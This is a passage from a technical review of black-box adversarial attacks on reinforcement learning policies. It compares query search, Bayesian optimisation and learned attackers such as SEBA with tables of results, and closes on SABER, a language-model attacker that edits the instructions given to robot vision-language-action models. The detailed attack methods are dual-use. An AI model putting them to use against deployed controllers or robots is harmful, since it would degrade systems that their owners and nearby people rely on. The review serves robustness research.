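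On HalfCheetah, evolution strategies needed about 2.9 million time steps, equivalent to 2,900 full episodes, to match a policy that trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard training method, had learned in 5 million steps. The network had about 5,700 weights, so estimating its gradient once by central differences would have taken about 11,400 episodes. On Hopper, evolution strategies needed about seven times as many steps as TRPO. On Atari, they used a billion frames per game, equivalent to more than 9,000 half-hour plays. Their policies did better than those of A3C, a competing method, in 23 games and worse in 28.

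These experiments trained policies rather than attacking them, but they show that returns alone can guide a search over thousands of numbers. Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty of such a search depends on how many directions matter, which may be far fewer than the number of parameters. For example, giving a linear model every input twice doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder once the step size and learning rate are adjusted.

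### The relation to policy gradients

The attacker could also add randomness at each time step instead of once per episode. Suppose the rule draws each perturbation δ<sub>t</sub> at random, with probability density *p*<sub>w</sub>(δ<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>). The policy-gradient method REINFORCE then gives the slope of the expected return *J* as

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_w \log p_w(\delta_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

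If the return *R* was high, the formula credits every perturbation in the episode, including those that had no effect. Salimans and colleagues show that the variance of this estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps *T* when the return depends only weakly on any one action. Evolution strategies draw one random list for the whole episode, so their variance does not depend on *T* in this way. In a test on Pong, they learned about equally fast whether the agent chose a new action on every frame or on every fourth.

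Qiu and colleagues proved an equivalence under which evolution strategies are REINFORCE applied to a task with *T* = 1, where the only action is drawing the list *w* + *hu* and its reward is the whole return. The method therefore treats the episode as a single event and can't use anything that happens within it.

Unpaired episodes also need a baseline. HalfCheetah's returns are about 7,117 and vary by only 98, so without a baseline the attacker would need about 5,300 times as many episodes to reach the same accuracy. Measuring the return of the unaltered rule would provide one, but this takes extra episodes and the result is itself noisy. Qiu and colleagues instead use the average of recent measurements, which they also reuse in later gradient estimates. Both ideas suit an attacker who needs a whole episode for each measurement, although the older episodes tested slightly different rules.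 Their experiments covered artificial functions, a black-box attack and the fine-tuning of language models, but not episode returns.

### When to search over parameters and when over actions

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, compared the two kinds of search mathematically. They studied how to train a policy, but an attacker's perturbation rule is also a kind of policy, whose "action" is the perturbation. For a rule with *m* parameters that perturbs *d* inputs over *T* steps, their upper bounds on the number of samples become

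$$\text{parameter search: } O\left(\frac{m^2}{\kappa^3}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{action search: } O\left(\frac{d^2\,T^4}{\kappa^4}\right)$$

Here κ is the target for the squared length of the gradient. When the gradient is small, small changes to the rule no longer help much, but the attack may still be weak. Doubling the episode's length increases only the bound for action search, by a factor of 16, while doubling the number of parameters increases only the bound for parameter search, by a factor of 4. If the environment has almost no randomness, the bound for parameter search improves to *m*²/κ².

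The action search in this analysis changes the action at one randomly chosen step of each episode and measures the total cost from that step onwards. It then uses the derivative of the rule to convert this measurement into an update to the rule's parameters. An attacker can compute this derivative because the rule is its own, even though it can't compute the victim's derivatives. The search tests only one step out of *T*, so it must multiply each estimate by *T*, which also multiplies the noise. For an attacker that sees only the episode return, the rewards earned before the chosen step add more noise.

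Another advantage of parameter search is that it can use mirrored pairs, because the attacker can always run another episode with the opposite change to the rule. Action search would have to reach the same state twice to test opposite changes there, which it can't count on in a random environment unless the simulator can save and restore its state.

The bounds require the return to vary smoothly with the rule's parameters and to stay below a fixed limit regardless of episode length. Action search needs further smoothness assumptions about the actions. Because the bounds are upper limits that omit constant factors, they describe how the number of episodes needed may grow but can't predict that number for a particular task.

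Experiments by Vemula and colleagues agreed with the general pattern. They trained linear policies for HalfCheetah and the simulated robot Swimmer, giving action search and parameter search the same number of samples. Action search did better in short episodes and parameter search did better in longer ones, up to 200 steps, the longest they tried. Action search also did better in a one-step task, recognising handwritten digits with a network of 21,840 parameters. These results therefore favour parameter search for a constant or linear perturbation rule in a 1,000-step episode. The choice is less clear for a large network that computes perturbations for images. The bound grows with the square of the network's parameter count, but the results of Salimans and colleagues suggest that this count can overstate the difficulty.

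### Bayesian optimisation over whole rollouts

If each episode is expensive, the attacker can put more computation into choosing the next one. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For every untested list *w*, the model gives a predicted result μ(*w*) and a standard deviation *s*(*w*) that reflects the uncertainty. To find a low result, one common version next tests the list with the smallest value of

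$$\mu(w) - \sqrt{\beta}\; s(w)$$

where β determines how much the search favours uncertain candidates. Suppose that √β is 2, one candidate has a predicted result of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has a predicted result of 8 with a standard deviation of 4. Their values are 3 and 0, so the search tests the second candidate, which looks worse on average but could turn out much lower.

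*Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses Bayesian optimisation to find failures in simulated control systems. In one test, which attacks observations, a car approaches an obstacle 5 metres away and receives 100 sensor readings of the obstacle's position. The search can set each reading anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5 metres. The result of a run is the smallest distance between the car and the obstacle, which is negative if they collide. In 250 runs, Bayesian optimisation found more collisions than random sampling did. Averaged over ten repetitions, its worst collision took the car 1.4 centimetres past the obstacle, compared with 0.7 centimetres for random sampling. However, the controller was a simple linear formula, not a learned policy.

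Ghosh and colleagues' other tests used policies trained with PPO and DDPG, but varied settings such as the starting position, the goal and the car's maximum speed. A run counted as unsafe only if it broke a combination of several conditions, and they got the best results by modelling each condition separately. When they modelled only the combined score for a PPO policy in the mountain car task, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, Bayesian optimisation found fewer failures than random sampling. The combined score switches abruptly from one condition to another, which a smooth statistical model fits badly. A return-only attacker may face the same problem, because it has just one number to model and the return can also change abruptly, for example when a robot falls.

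Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, applied Bayesian optimisation to a wider range of learned controllers. Their attack slightly shifts a state from a safe run and starts a new simulated run from the shifted state. This changes the true state of the environment as well as what the policy observes, whereas an observation attack changes only what the policy observes. For example, if the attack shifts a robot's joint by 0.02, the simulated physics continues from the shifted position, and the policy observes that position correctly.

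The search tried to minimise the worst safety margin during the rollout, such as the robot's lowest height above a threshold, and did not use the return. The percentages below are the shares of rollouts that broke a safety condition, for eight of the 20 controllers tested:

| Controller and training method | Random search | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TRPO | 1.71% | 1.97% |
| HalfCheetah, ACKTR | 0.90% | 14.54% |
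| Ant (four-legged robot), PPO | 1.47% | 11.78% |
| Humanoid, PPO | 0.38% | 2.00% |
| Pendulum, DDPG | 0.03% | 8.72% |
| Eight-car platoon, DDPG | 0.72% | 4.13% |
| F-16 aircraft, PPO | 0.01% | 2.60% |
| Helicopter, DDPG | 0.00% | 0.26% |

Bayesian optimisation had the higher rate for all 20 controllers, although the difference for Hopper with TRPO was small. The rates do not measure how quickly each method found its first failure. Once Bayesian optimisation has found a failure, it tends to test similar states, so a high rate may reflect many versions of the same failure.

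The task was also much smaller than perturbing a whole episode. Each rollout involved a single shift at its start, and for most controllers the attack had to choose between 2 and 29 numbers for that shift. For the humanoid robot, Xiong and colleagues searched only the nine features that best predicted failure in earlier attacks. The search still used 40 rollouts for each state it attacked, or 40,000 to attack every state in a 1,000-step run.

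Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, reduced the computation needed for testing by combining an accurate simulator with a less accurate one that took less computation to run. They assumed that an accurate run took five times as much computation as a less accurate one, and chose each test by how much information it was likely to provide for the computation it used. On a cart that balances a pole, this cut the number of accurate runs by an average of 10 to 20 per cent, depending on how the two simulators differed. An attacker could screen perturbation rules in the same way, but these tests too varied the environment's settings and not just the observations.

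### The attacker's own decision process

Evolution strategies and Bayesian optimisation treat the episode as a sealed box. An attacker who can see inside it has a much more useful description of the problem. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that, when the victim policy is fixed and has no memory, finding the best attack amounts to solving an ordinary Markov decision process. The victim becomes part of the attacker's environment. The attacker's action is the false observation *ŝ*, and the next state follows with probability

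$$\hat p(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\; p(s' \mid s, a)$$

The sum covers every action the victim might take after observing *ŝ*, each weighted by its probability. The attacker's reward at each step is the negative of the victim's reward, and a large penalty rules out false observations beyond the bound.

A Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The best attack therefore needs no randomness or memory of earlier steps, even though its effects may build up over the whole episode. If the attacker knows the environment's rules and the victim's responses, value iteration converges to the value of the best attack. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 rounds reduce it to a hundredth of its initial size.

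A grid world in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues illustrates the result. The agent follows an optimal route to a target, using a table instead of a neural network. The attacker may shift the agent's observed position by one square. The best attack repeatedly leads the agent into a trap, so the agent's losses grow without limit.

An attacker who doesn't know the environment's rules can treat the victim as a black box and learn the attack with any standard reinforcement learning method. These methods normally use the reward at each step. An attacker who sees only the episode return could set every reward to zero until the last step, then use the return as the final reward. But that reward depends on the whole episode, so the current state is no longer enough to predict it. Adding the running total of rewards to the state would fix this, but this attacker can't see the running total.

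### How rewards at each step help

Per-step rewards show roughly where the harm occurred. A HalfCheetah policy earns about 7.1 per step. Suppose a perturbation at step 400 makes it stumble, lowering its reward by 5 at each of the next ten steps, for a total loss of 50. The whole return has a standard deviation of 98, so detecting the loss at two standard errors takes about 31 episodes with the perturbation and 31 without. If the noise at different steps is independent, the sum of the ten affected rewards has a standard deviation of only 9.8, and one episode of each kind is enough.

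They also help separate the effects of different perturbations. In the earlier example with 1,000 random choices, each worth plus or minus 1, the attacker needed about 4,000 episodes to detect the effect of one step by averaging returns. If each effect is spread evenly over ten steps, starting with the step of the choice, the attacker can ignore the rest of the episode. Then only the choices at nearby steps add noise, and about 23 episodes are enough.

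Some perturbations do harm only much later, which a short window would miss. Reinforcement learning methods handle this by estimating the value of each state, so the attacker can tell that a perturbation was harmful as soon as it leads to a state from which the victim policy can expect little further reward. A 1,000-step episode provides 1,000 examples for these estimates, each consisting of a state, a perturbation, a reward and the next state. The benefit is smaller when rewards are rare. In a game whose only reward is a win or loss on the last step, the per-step rewards contain no more information than the return, although the attacker can still learn from the sequence of states.

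### Polynomial bounds and their assumptions

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the attacker's own decision process to cover attacks on states, observations, actions and rewards, separately or together. They divided each time step into four stages, one for each place where an attacker could intervene. An attack on observations alone is the case where the attacker can change nothing at the other three stages. They proved that an attacker can learn an optimal attack from a number of samples that is polynomial in the numbers of states, observations and actions, but they did not work out the degree of the polynomial.

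The result has several assumptions:

1. The victim's policy is fixed and uses either no memory or a limited amount. If it has memory, the attacker's process has to include the contents, which can make it much larger.
2. The sets of states, observations and actions are finite.
3. The attacker sees the true state, the observation, the action and the reward at every time step, so the result doesn't cover return-only feedback.
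4. The proof relies on an earlier theorem about a learner who can request a sample of what follows any action in any state. A simulator that can start from any state allows this, but a running robot does not. Other learning algorithms have polynomial guarantees without such requests, though their bounds are different.

The guarantee is useful in a small environment. McMahan and colleagues tested a 10 by 10 grid in which an agent had 20 steps to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and the attacker could act only in two corner regions. The best observation attack lowered the agent's return from 3 to −100, the equivalent of entering lava five times. They computed this attack with full knowledge of the grid and the policy, so the experiment does not show how many samples a learner would need to find it.

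Deep reinforcement learning involves far larger problems. Dividing each of HalfCheetah's 17 inputs into just ten levels gives 10<sup>17</sup> combinations, and visiting each once would take 10<sup>14</sup> episodes. The paper also covers linear problems, in which the transition probabilities, rewards and victim's action probabilities are linear functions of known features. The number of episodes needed then depends on the number of features rather than the number of states, and the attacker's process needs at most one more feature than the environment or the victim, whichever has more. A deep network's action probabilities aren't normally linear in known features. To attack a deep policy, an attacker can train a neural network that generalises from the states it has visited to similar ones, but it is no longer guaranteed to find the best attack.

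## Attackers trained in advance from rewards

An attacker can search for perturbations before the attack by training a neural network that takes in the true observation and outputs a perturbation, with the negative of the victim's reward as the network's reward. After training, the network computes each perturbation in a single pass, so the attack itself needs no side queries and would not show up in a count of the victim's inputs. Training, however, can take millions of queries.

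### Learning a perturbation for every state

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, objected that earlier attacks were heuristics built on methods for fooling image classifiers. They looked instead for the attack that best achieves a stated goal, such as minimizing the victim's average reward. When the victim is fixed, finding this attack amounts to solving a Markov decision process, so they could train the attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacker needs to see states and rewards, but not the victim's weights. For victims that observe images, Russo and Proutiere first reduced each image to a few features. Sun and colleagues point out that choosing those features takes expert knowledge, which an attacker may not have.

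Zhang and colleagues turned the same idea into a widely used attack in their 2021 paper. It works as follows:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state *s* and draws a perturbation Δ at random from a distribution that it computes from *s*.
2. The attacker clips Δ to the bound ε and gives *s* + Δ to the victim.
3. The victim acts, and the environment returns a reward *r* and the next state *s*′.
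4. The attacker records *s*, Δ, −*r* and *s*′. After each batch of records, PPO updates the network.

The records don't include the victim's action, so this attacker doesn't need to see any of the policy's output. In that respect it needs less than an attacker that relies on action-only feedback. But it needs the true state and the reward at every step, and many episodes of practice against the victim.

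Zhang and colleagues tested it on PPO policies for four simulated robots. The table also includes the snooping attack of Inkawhich and colleagues, which makes no queries. Some of the victim policies in the table are ones that Zhang and colleagues had trained to respond smoothly to small changes in their input.

| Robot and number of inputs | ε | No attack | Random noise | Snooping | Learned attacker | Learned attacker, smooth victim |
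|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 2,234 | 636 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d, 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,786 | 1,086 | 2,908 |
| HalfCheetah, 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,637 | −660 | 3,028 |
| Ant, 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 3,668 | −872 | 2,511 |

Training over whole episodes let the learned attacker make returns negative. The strongest earlier attack made HalfCheetah and Ant stop moving, which left them with a small positive return, while the learned attacker made them run backwards.

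These returns are from the most harmful of many attackers that Zhang and colleagues trained with different settings. They chose the result for the strongest earlier attack in the same way. But a real attacker would also use victim queries and environment steps on every failed attempt.

Smooth victim policies were more robust to the learned attacker but earned less reward without an attack. The smooth HalfCheetah policy lost only about 600 points to the attacker, but it scored 3,632 without one, half as much as the ordinary policy. Russo and Proutiere had also found that smooth policies are less prone to attack, and that recurrent policies are more resilient.

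The 2021 results suggest that memory alone does little to protect a policy. Under the worst of six kinds of attack, an ordinary recurrent policy for HalfCheetah scored −886, slightly below the −660 of the policy without memory. When Zhang and colleagues trained the recurrent policy and a learned attacker in alternation, the worst score rose to 2,485. Adding a penalty for abrupt responses raised it to 4,806. Sun and colleagues then used this policy's gradients to attack it and lowered its score to 2,576, so a policy's score against a learned black-box attacker does not establish how it would do in the worst case.

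### Why the method stalls on images

On the small robots, the learned attacker does about as well as one that has access to the victim's weights. PA-AD, by Sun and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to decide how the victim's action should change, then uses the victim's gradients to find the perturbation. It lowered HalfCheetah's reward to −356, compared with −660 for the learned attacker, but did more harm to the other three robots. The gap was widest on Ant, the robot with the most inputs, where PA-AD lowered the reward to −2,580.

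The learned attacker was largely ineffective on Atari. Sun and colleagues trained it against 13 DQN and A2C victims, with as many training steps as PA-AD. It never lowered the average score more than 9 per cent below the score under random noise. In Pong, with ε = 0.0002, it lowered a DQN's score from 21 to 20, while PA-AD lowered it to −21. In RoadRunner, it lowered the DQN's score from 46,278 to 43,615, while PA-AD lowered it to 0.

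The number of values the attacker must choose explains much of this. It picks 17 numbers per step for HalfCheetah and 28,224 for an Atari observation. Before training, its perturbations are close to random noise. If the victim's loss is linear and equally steep in all *d* inputs, random signs move it by about √*d* units, while the right signs would move it by *d*. For Atari, the untrained attack is therefore about 168 times weaker than the best one. When ε is tiny, it almost never changes the victim's action. The rewards then look the same whatever the attacker tries, so it can't learn from them.

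PA-AD avoids the problem because its learned part only picks one of at most 18 target actions. A black-box attacker could also learn only this choice and find each perturbation with a query search instead of gradients, but it would again need side queries at every step.

### Changing a generator's latent code

Another remedy is to give the attacker fewer numbers to choose. In *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and Sun (2022) had their attacker alter the latent code of an image generator. An encoder compresses the true frame into this code, the attacker adds a learned offset, and the generator turns the result into the frame that the victim receives. After each episode, REINFORCE updates the encoder and the offset, using the negative of the victim's rewards.

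Besides rewards, the generator learns from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish real frames from altered ones, and from three further losses. The first keeps the codes close to a normal distribution, the second penalises the total change to the frame, and the third uses the action to which the victim assigns the lowest probability at the true frame.

Yu and Sun correctly describe their attack as needing only the victim's outputs, but those outputs must include scores, or at least a ranking of the actions, to identify the least-preferred action. Finding that action also takes one extra query per training step, so the victim processes about 1.6 million inputs over the 800,000 training steps, half of them true frames and half altered ones. The least-preferred action may not be the most harmful, since the victims were A3C policies, whose probabilities do not estimate returns.

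It is also unclear how the third loss works. Training the generator to raise the probability that the victim picks a given action would require the gradient of that probability, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. The printed formula instead uses the logarithm of the attacker's own output, but that output is a latent code, not a list of action probabilities.

The attack performed well compared with the alternatives that don't require the victim's weights. The table compares it with the most harmful attack computed on a substitute policy, and with the Carlini–Wagner attack computed using the victim's own weights. The Carlini–Wagner attack is an optimisation that balances harm against the size of the perturbation.

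| Game | No attack | Best attack from a substitute | Yu and Sun | Carlini–Wagner, victim's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 345.8 | 44.4 | 38.2 | 3.5 |
| Pong | 20.6 | 19.5 | −12.1 | −19.5 |
| Chopper Command | 3,260 | 1,890 | 1,767 | 250 |

The advantage over substitutes is large only in Pong, where the substitutes' perturbations hardly transferred to the victims. The substitutes and victims had different network architectures.

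Yu and Sun penalise large perturbations but set no bound ε. In Breakout the average change was 0.000095 per input value, which adds up to about 2.7 over a stack of four frames. This is equivalent to turning two or three pixels from black to white, and the changes clustered around the ball and the paddle. The attack may therefore be more similar to the few-pixel attacks of Qu and colleagues than one would expect from the small average.

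Yu and Sun also retrained the attack with one component removed at a time. Without the least-preferred action, the attack had no effect in Pong, where the victim scored about 20.5. Removing either of the other two losses had the same result, which suggests fragile training as much as the value of any one signal. The Pong result is therefore weak evidence that rewards alone were not enough. In Breakout, the attack without the least-preferred action still cut the score to about 66.

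Russo and Proutiere published an attack that uses reinforcement learning against a deep reinforcement learning agent in 2019, and Zhang and colleagues published another in 2021. The paper describes its own, later attack as the first of this kind.

### How SEBA trains its generator

*SEBA*, released in November 2025 and presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, keeps the generator but doesn't use reinforcement learning to train it. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the victim's later rewards from altered frames. The attacker can compute the critic's gradient, since the critic belongs to the attacker, and that gradient gives a slope for every pixel where a reward gives one number for the whole frame. Training goes through these steps:

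1. The attacker records frames, actions and rewards while the victim acts in the real environment.
2. The attacker trains a world model on the recordings. It converts each frame into a sequence of discrete symbols, predicts the next symbols and the reward from the actions taken, and converts the symbols back into a frame.
3. With the generator fixed, the attacker gives the victim altered frames *s*′ and trains the critic *Q*(*s*′, *a*) on what follows. The target for each prediction is the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next altered frame:

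$$y = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s'_{\text{next}})}\big[Q(s'_{\text{next}}, a')\big]$$

4. With the critic fixed, the attacker trains the generator to lower the critic's prediction and to fool a discriminator *D*, which estimates the probability that a frame is unaltered. The generator's loss, averaged over a batch, is

$$-\log D(s') + \lambda\, Q(s', a)$$

5. The attacker alternates between the critic and the generator for 20 rounds, with 5,000 steps for each per round.

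Every perturbation stays within ε = 8/255, and λ is 1. The attacker needs to see the frames, the victim's actions and the rewards, but not scores.

The generator's loss depends on the victim's action *a*, but the victim's gradient is unavailable, so training holds *a* fixed and adjusts only the frame. In the real environment, changing the frame without changing the action would not affect the return. The critic's gradient with respect to the frame can still be useful because the critic's training data pair each altered frame with the action the victim took in response. If some pattern in the frame regularly leads to a bad action, the critic can learn to predict low rewards from the pattern itself.

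A test in the paper is consistent with this. When the critic learned from unaltered frames, it had no examples of what perturbations do, and the attack became weaker. On Walker Walk, where a simulated robot has to walk, the victim's return under attack rose from 35.7 to 118.1, still far below its normal return of 944.3. The weaker attack may have still worked because the generator learned to make a walking robot look like one that had stumbled, so the victim responded with the wrong movements.

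The world model reduces the number of environment steps but not the number of victim queries, because the attacker extends each real step with four imagined ones and must query the victim for its actions in those too. This is consistent with the reported totals of 160,000 environment steps and 800,000 victim queries, five times as many, which imply about 640,000 side queries on imagined frames. Without the world model, the attack was about as strong but needed all 800,000 steps in the real environment.

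### The comparison on five control tasks

The *SEBA* experiments used five simulated robot tasks in which the policy observes only images. The victims were trained with DrQ-SAC, a method for continuous actions. In the table, PGD (projected gradient descent) is the fast gradient sign method repeated in small steps, and MAD is a gradient attack that maximizes the change in the victim's action. Every attack used the same bound, and the returns are averages over ten random seeds.

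| Attack | Victim's weights? | Victim queries per step | Cheetah Run | Walker Walk | Walker Run | Reacher Hard | Hopper Stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 859.3 | 944.3 | 718.2 | 870.9 | 849.6 |
| PGD | Yes | 20 | 150.7 | 342.8 | 118.4 | 232.3 | 1.9 |
| MAD | Yes | 11 | 29.0 | 149.6 | 38.6 | 26.2 | 1.3 |
| PA-AD | Yes | 0 | 146.6 | 324.0 | 186.2 | 45.4 | 25.0 |
| SimBA | No | 400 | 52.2 | 68.8 | 32.9 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
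| Square Attack | No | 202 | 182.9 | 752.2 | 258.4 | 870.7 | 652.1 |
| Learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues | No | 0 | 271.7 | 631.3 | 325.9 | 592.6 | 331.9 |
| SEBA | No | 0 | 1.6 | 35.7 | 17.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The victim's average return was lowest under SEBA on every task, although the best attacks differed negligibly on Hopper Stand. The learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues, adapted to images with the same generator design, used 4 million environment steps and 4 million victim queries in training. SEBA reduced the return far more with 4% of the steps and 20% of the queries.

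This is the clearest evidence that a critic's gradient helps when the attacker has to choose thousands of numbers. It doesn't show that the attacker needs all of SEBA's parts. Removing the discriminator made the altered frames easier to tell from real ones but had little effect on the returns, and it strengthened the attack on Walker Walk.

In another test, SEBA tried to keep one component of the action, which can range from −1 to 1, within a chosen interval 0.2 wide. It succeeded at 91 to 99 per cent of steps, depending on the task, while PGD succeeded at 37 to 77 per cent.

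### Two results that need explaining

SimBA uses only queries, yet it did more harm on four of the five tasks than PGD, which uses the policy's weights. An attacker with the weights can also run any query-only attack, so PGD's weaker results can't be due to a limit on what attackers can do with the weights. The main paper doesn't state which loss each comparison attack used, so the gap has several possible causes.

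The most likely explanation for PGD's weaker results is its loss. PGD may have been good at lowering a per-step loss that had little to do with the return. MAD also follows the victim's gradients, and it did more harm than PGD on every task and more than SimBA on two, so a gradient attack on these policies can work well if it has a suitable objective.

PGD's starting point could also matter if the attack tries to increase the squared distance between the victim's new action and its original one. With no perturbation, that distance is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and PGD can't take a first step unless it starts from a random perturbation. SimBA doesn't have this problem because it tries changes and compares the results.

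The steering test also suggests that PGD was poorly set up. Moving one component of an action into an interval requires no planning, and access to the policy's weights should make it easy. On Walker Walk, PGD succeeded at only 37 per cent of steps, compared with 91 per cent for SEBA. If both attacks used the same perturbation bound, suitable perturbations existed at most of the steps where PGD failed.

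SimBA's own result is also surprising, because changing one input value at a time for 400 queries seems too weak an attack to make a walking robot fail. DrQ policies usually observe three stacked colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 63,504 input values. At about 1.45 queries per change, the rate SimBA needed on photographs, 400 queries would alter some 275 values, or 0.4 per cent of them, each by at most 8/255. The experiment may have used the version of SimBA with low-frequency patterns, which changes every pixel at once, but the main paper doesn't specify the version.

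Square Attack's result is even stranger on Reacher Hard, where a two-jointed arm has to reach a small target. The average return was 870.9 without the attack and 870.7 with it, and the standard deviations were 90.43 and 90.38. These figures are so close that the attack probably changed almost nothing in any of the ten runs. The policy is still vulnerable to SimBA, which cut its return to 2.7.

Square Attack compares the scores of discrete actions, but a policy that outputs two joint torques has no such scores, so the attack needs a replacement loss. If that loss were unsuitable or had the wrong sign, the search would keep squares that don't affect the arm's movement. The attack can't have stopped early, because it used 202 queries per step. The arm may also tolerate small errors once it has reached the target, but that wouldn't explain why SimBA did so much better.

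Giving PGD, SimBA and Square Attack the same loss, and recording how far each one moved the action, would distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does this, the comparison is better evidence that SEBA is a strong attack than of how the other methods rank. SEBA reduced four of the five returns to under 3 per cent of normal and the fifth to under 4 per cent.

### When training in advance saves queries

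An attacker who trains in advance pays once, while an attacker who searches pays at every step. SEBA's 800,000 training queries are equal to

$$\frac{800{,}000}{400} = 2{,}000$$

steps of SimBA, or two episodes of 1,000 steps. Someone who wants to spoil a single episode would use half as many queries with SimBA. From the third episode on, SEBA uses fewer, and after 100 episodes SimBA has used 40 million.

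The break-even point comes later if the attacker perturbs only a few important frames, which saves queries with SimBA but not with SEBA. With six attacked frames per episode, as in the Breakout attack of Qu and colleagues that perturbs the fewest frames, SimBA would need 2,400 queries per episode, and SEBA would need fewer queries in total only after 333 episodes. If finding good settings for SEBA takes ten training runs, the original break-even point rises from two episodes to 20. If the owner replaces the victim policy, the attacker may have to train again, since the generator has learned the weaknesses of one policy on one task.

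Besides victim queries, SEBA needs 160,000 steps of practice in the environment (160 episodes of 1,000 steps), whereas SimBA needs no such practice. At 20 steps a second, this takes over two hours, during which the victim repeatedly performs badly. The owner of a physical robot would probably notice, so an attacker would want to practice on a copy of the policy in a simulator.

SEBA has the advantage in speed because SimBA has to send its 400 queries one after another. At 1 millisecond each, they take eight times as long as a 50-millisecond step, so an attacker who can't pause the environment can't run SimBA in this form, however few episodes they attack.

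### SEBA on Atari

On three Atari games, SEBA trained with 80,000 environment steps and 400,000 victim queries. PA-AD and the learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues each used 2 million steps and 2 million queries.

| Game | No attack | Learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues | SEBA | PA-AD, victim's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 34 | 32 | 10 | 6 |
| Pong | 21 | 18 | 3 | −21 |
| Alien | 8,858 | 7,400 | 982 | 443 |

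The white-box attack, PA-AD, was stronger than SEBA in all three games. The difference was largest in Pong, where the victim lost every point under PA-AD but still won on average under SEBA. SEBA beat two other attacks that used the victim's weights, MAD and one based on a critic's gradients.

The learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues had little effect, as in the earlier tests by Sun and colleagues. *SEBA* doesn't report results for SimBA or Square Attack on these games, so it is unclear whether a search at every step would have done better. It also describes the victims inconsistently, as PPO agents in one place and as agents trained with Rainbow, an extension of DQN, in another.

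### Learning to edit a robot's instructions

The same approach works when the attacker changes words instead of pixels. *SABER* (2026) targets the written instructions given to vision-language-action models. Its attacker is a language model that makes small, plausible edits to the instruction, up to a fixed limit, without access to the victim's weights. It learns from the rewards of trial runs using GRPO, a training method that reinforces attempts that did better than the average of a group of attempts at the same task.

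Credit assignment is easier when the attacker edits the instruction than when it attacks every frame. If the instruction stays the same throughout an episode, the attacker makes only one choice, and the result of the run directly measures its effect. The edits are discrete, so the attacker has no gradient with respect to the words to estimate. Each measurement still takes a full run of the robot or its simulator.
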